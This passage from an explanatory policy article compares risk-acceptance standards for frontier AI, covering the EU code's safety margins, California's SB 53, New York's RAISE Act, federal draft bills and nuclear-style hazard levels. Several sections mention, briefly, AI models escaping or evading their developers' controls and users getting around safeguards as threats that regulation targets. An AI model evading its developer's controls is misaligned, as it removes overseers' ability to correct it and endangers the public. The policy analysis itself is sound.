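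A limit on total harm can also be unfair to a minority who bear most of the risk, like the hospital patients in the earlier example. Older industries deal with this partly by limiting the risk to each person as well as the risk of large accidents. American rules for some oil and gas sites set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable.

Limits on individual risk don't transfer easily to AI, because the people exposed may include everyone. Many regulators limit each person's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. For a factory with 10,000 neighbours, this permits one expected death in a century. For a world population of about 8 billion, it permits 8,000 expected deaths a year. An AI regulator therefore needs a limit on total harm as well. Most of the people who bear the risk also live in other countries and have no vote on the limit, a problem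 that nuclear regulators largely avoid.

### The EU code: a process with a safety margin

The European Union has gone furthest in writing risk acceptance into rules for general-purpose AI. Its AI Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic" risks. A sample framework from METR (2025) describes these as risks that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

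A developer that signs this chapter has to define measurable tiers for each of the main systemic risks. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities, though the developer can add estimates of risk, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For some other risks, the developer can use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It then has to explain how it uses the tiers or criteria to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, it has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it continues developing, selling or using the model.

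The code also requires a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. These uncertainties tend to grow with capability, so a developer that applies the code honestly should leave a larger margin for a more capable model. But the code requires only an "appropriate" margin. One developer could stay a factor of two below its limit and another a factor of a hundred, and each could argue that it had complied.

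The code therefore sets a process, not a failure rate. It is stricter than a duty to publish, because the developer has to justify its criteria to the EU's AI Office and act on the result. Signing the code is voluntary, but the obligations in the AI Act are binding and have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026. It could make the code much more demanding without amending it, by rejecting safety margins it considers too small.

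### California and New York: developers choose the standard

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as through weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

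The 2001 British guidance said that an accident killing 50 people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. California's law also uses 50 deaths, but it refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk and gives no frequency. The developer decides what probability is acceptable, which tests to run and what failure rate counts as a pass.

SB 53 requires more than publication, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for not following its own framework. But this gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a company can be caught breaking a promise to keep its failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but probably not a promise of "robust" safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislation increasingly uses these company policies as a source and reference point. If the law enforces whatever the companies wrote, they determine how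 strict it is. A minimum standard for what a framework must measure would help, and California could encourage one as it puts the law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state's choices at this stage will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This would have set a risk limit in words, which courts could have made more specific over time. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it mainly requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents, though it gives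 them only 72 hours to report. Neither state sets a permitted failure rate or requires one to fall as models improve.

### Proposals for federal rules

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary testing. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September. Even if it contains strict limits, outsiders cannot check whether a model meets them, and the surveyed experts valued that ability to check more than any other quality.

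Members of Congress, companies and campaigners have proposed binding rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft bill by Senate negotiators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) described one that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its own, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December. The policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) contains another proposal and lists no author or sponsor.

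| Proposal | What it would fix | When the government or law could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care for AI companies | If the model is unsafe | Draft, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Regular evaluations by registered outsiders | If it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm | Shown to lawmakers by October 2026 |
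| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard levels, with safeguards for each, and resident federal examiners | Not specified | Policy paper, not a bill |
| *AI Threat Prevention Act* | Independent testing before use or release | If it is among the most dangerous systems, which the law would ban | Proposal, December 2026 |

All four focus on processes and powers, and none is law. The Future of Life Institute noted in December that no federal law required a risk evaluation before release.

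Anthropic's draft comes closest to a numerical limit. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a danger would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

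The word "imminent" could make this limit very loose. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, and the frequency is 50 times the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people. Yet a company could argue that such an attack is not imminent, because it probably won't happen this year. A trigger based on both probability and severity would cover this case. Anthropic's trigger would work better against a danger that is already unfolding. The draft would also override some state laws.

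### Hazard levels borrowed from nuclear and biological safety

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* calls for stronger safeguards for more dangerous AI. Under its proposal, NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires.

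The paper takes its model from the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set for laboratories. The Energy Department classifies a facility by how far the harm could reach if radioactive material escaped with nothing to stop it. A laboratory's biosafety level determines its equipment, building design and working practices. At the highest level, staff handle the most dangerous viruses in sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. Neither system relies mainly on a permitted failure rate. This suits AI in one respect, because officials can require strong safeguards without first proving that a failure is as rare as one in a million.

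But a model's hazard is harder to measure than that of a virus or a quantity of plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, whereas a model can move up a level when its developer gives it new tools or when users learn to get more out of it, for example by writing better prompts. The agencies would need rules for reclassifying models, or they could repeat the mistake made with MCAS, which stayed in the same severity class after Boeing made it more powerful.

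The paper's examiners would work inside the leading companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while developers were still building a model, and would consider only national security. This could let them notice a new ability long before an annual audit would reveal it. Military systems would need documented risk assessments and independent testing before deployment, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

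Examiners would still have to decide whether a safeguard is good enough, and the paper gives no failure rate for them to apply. The agencies could add a maximum failure rate for each hazard level to the guidance, as the FAA did for aircraft. For failures common enough to measure, such as a filter missing dangerous requests, the maximum could fall as the hazard level rises. For the rarest catastrophes, examiners could instead check that several independent safeguards are in place and that each meets a failure rate that testing can confirm.
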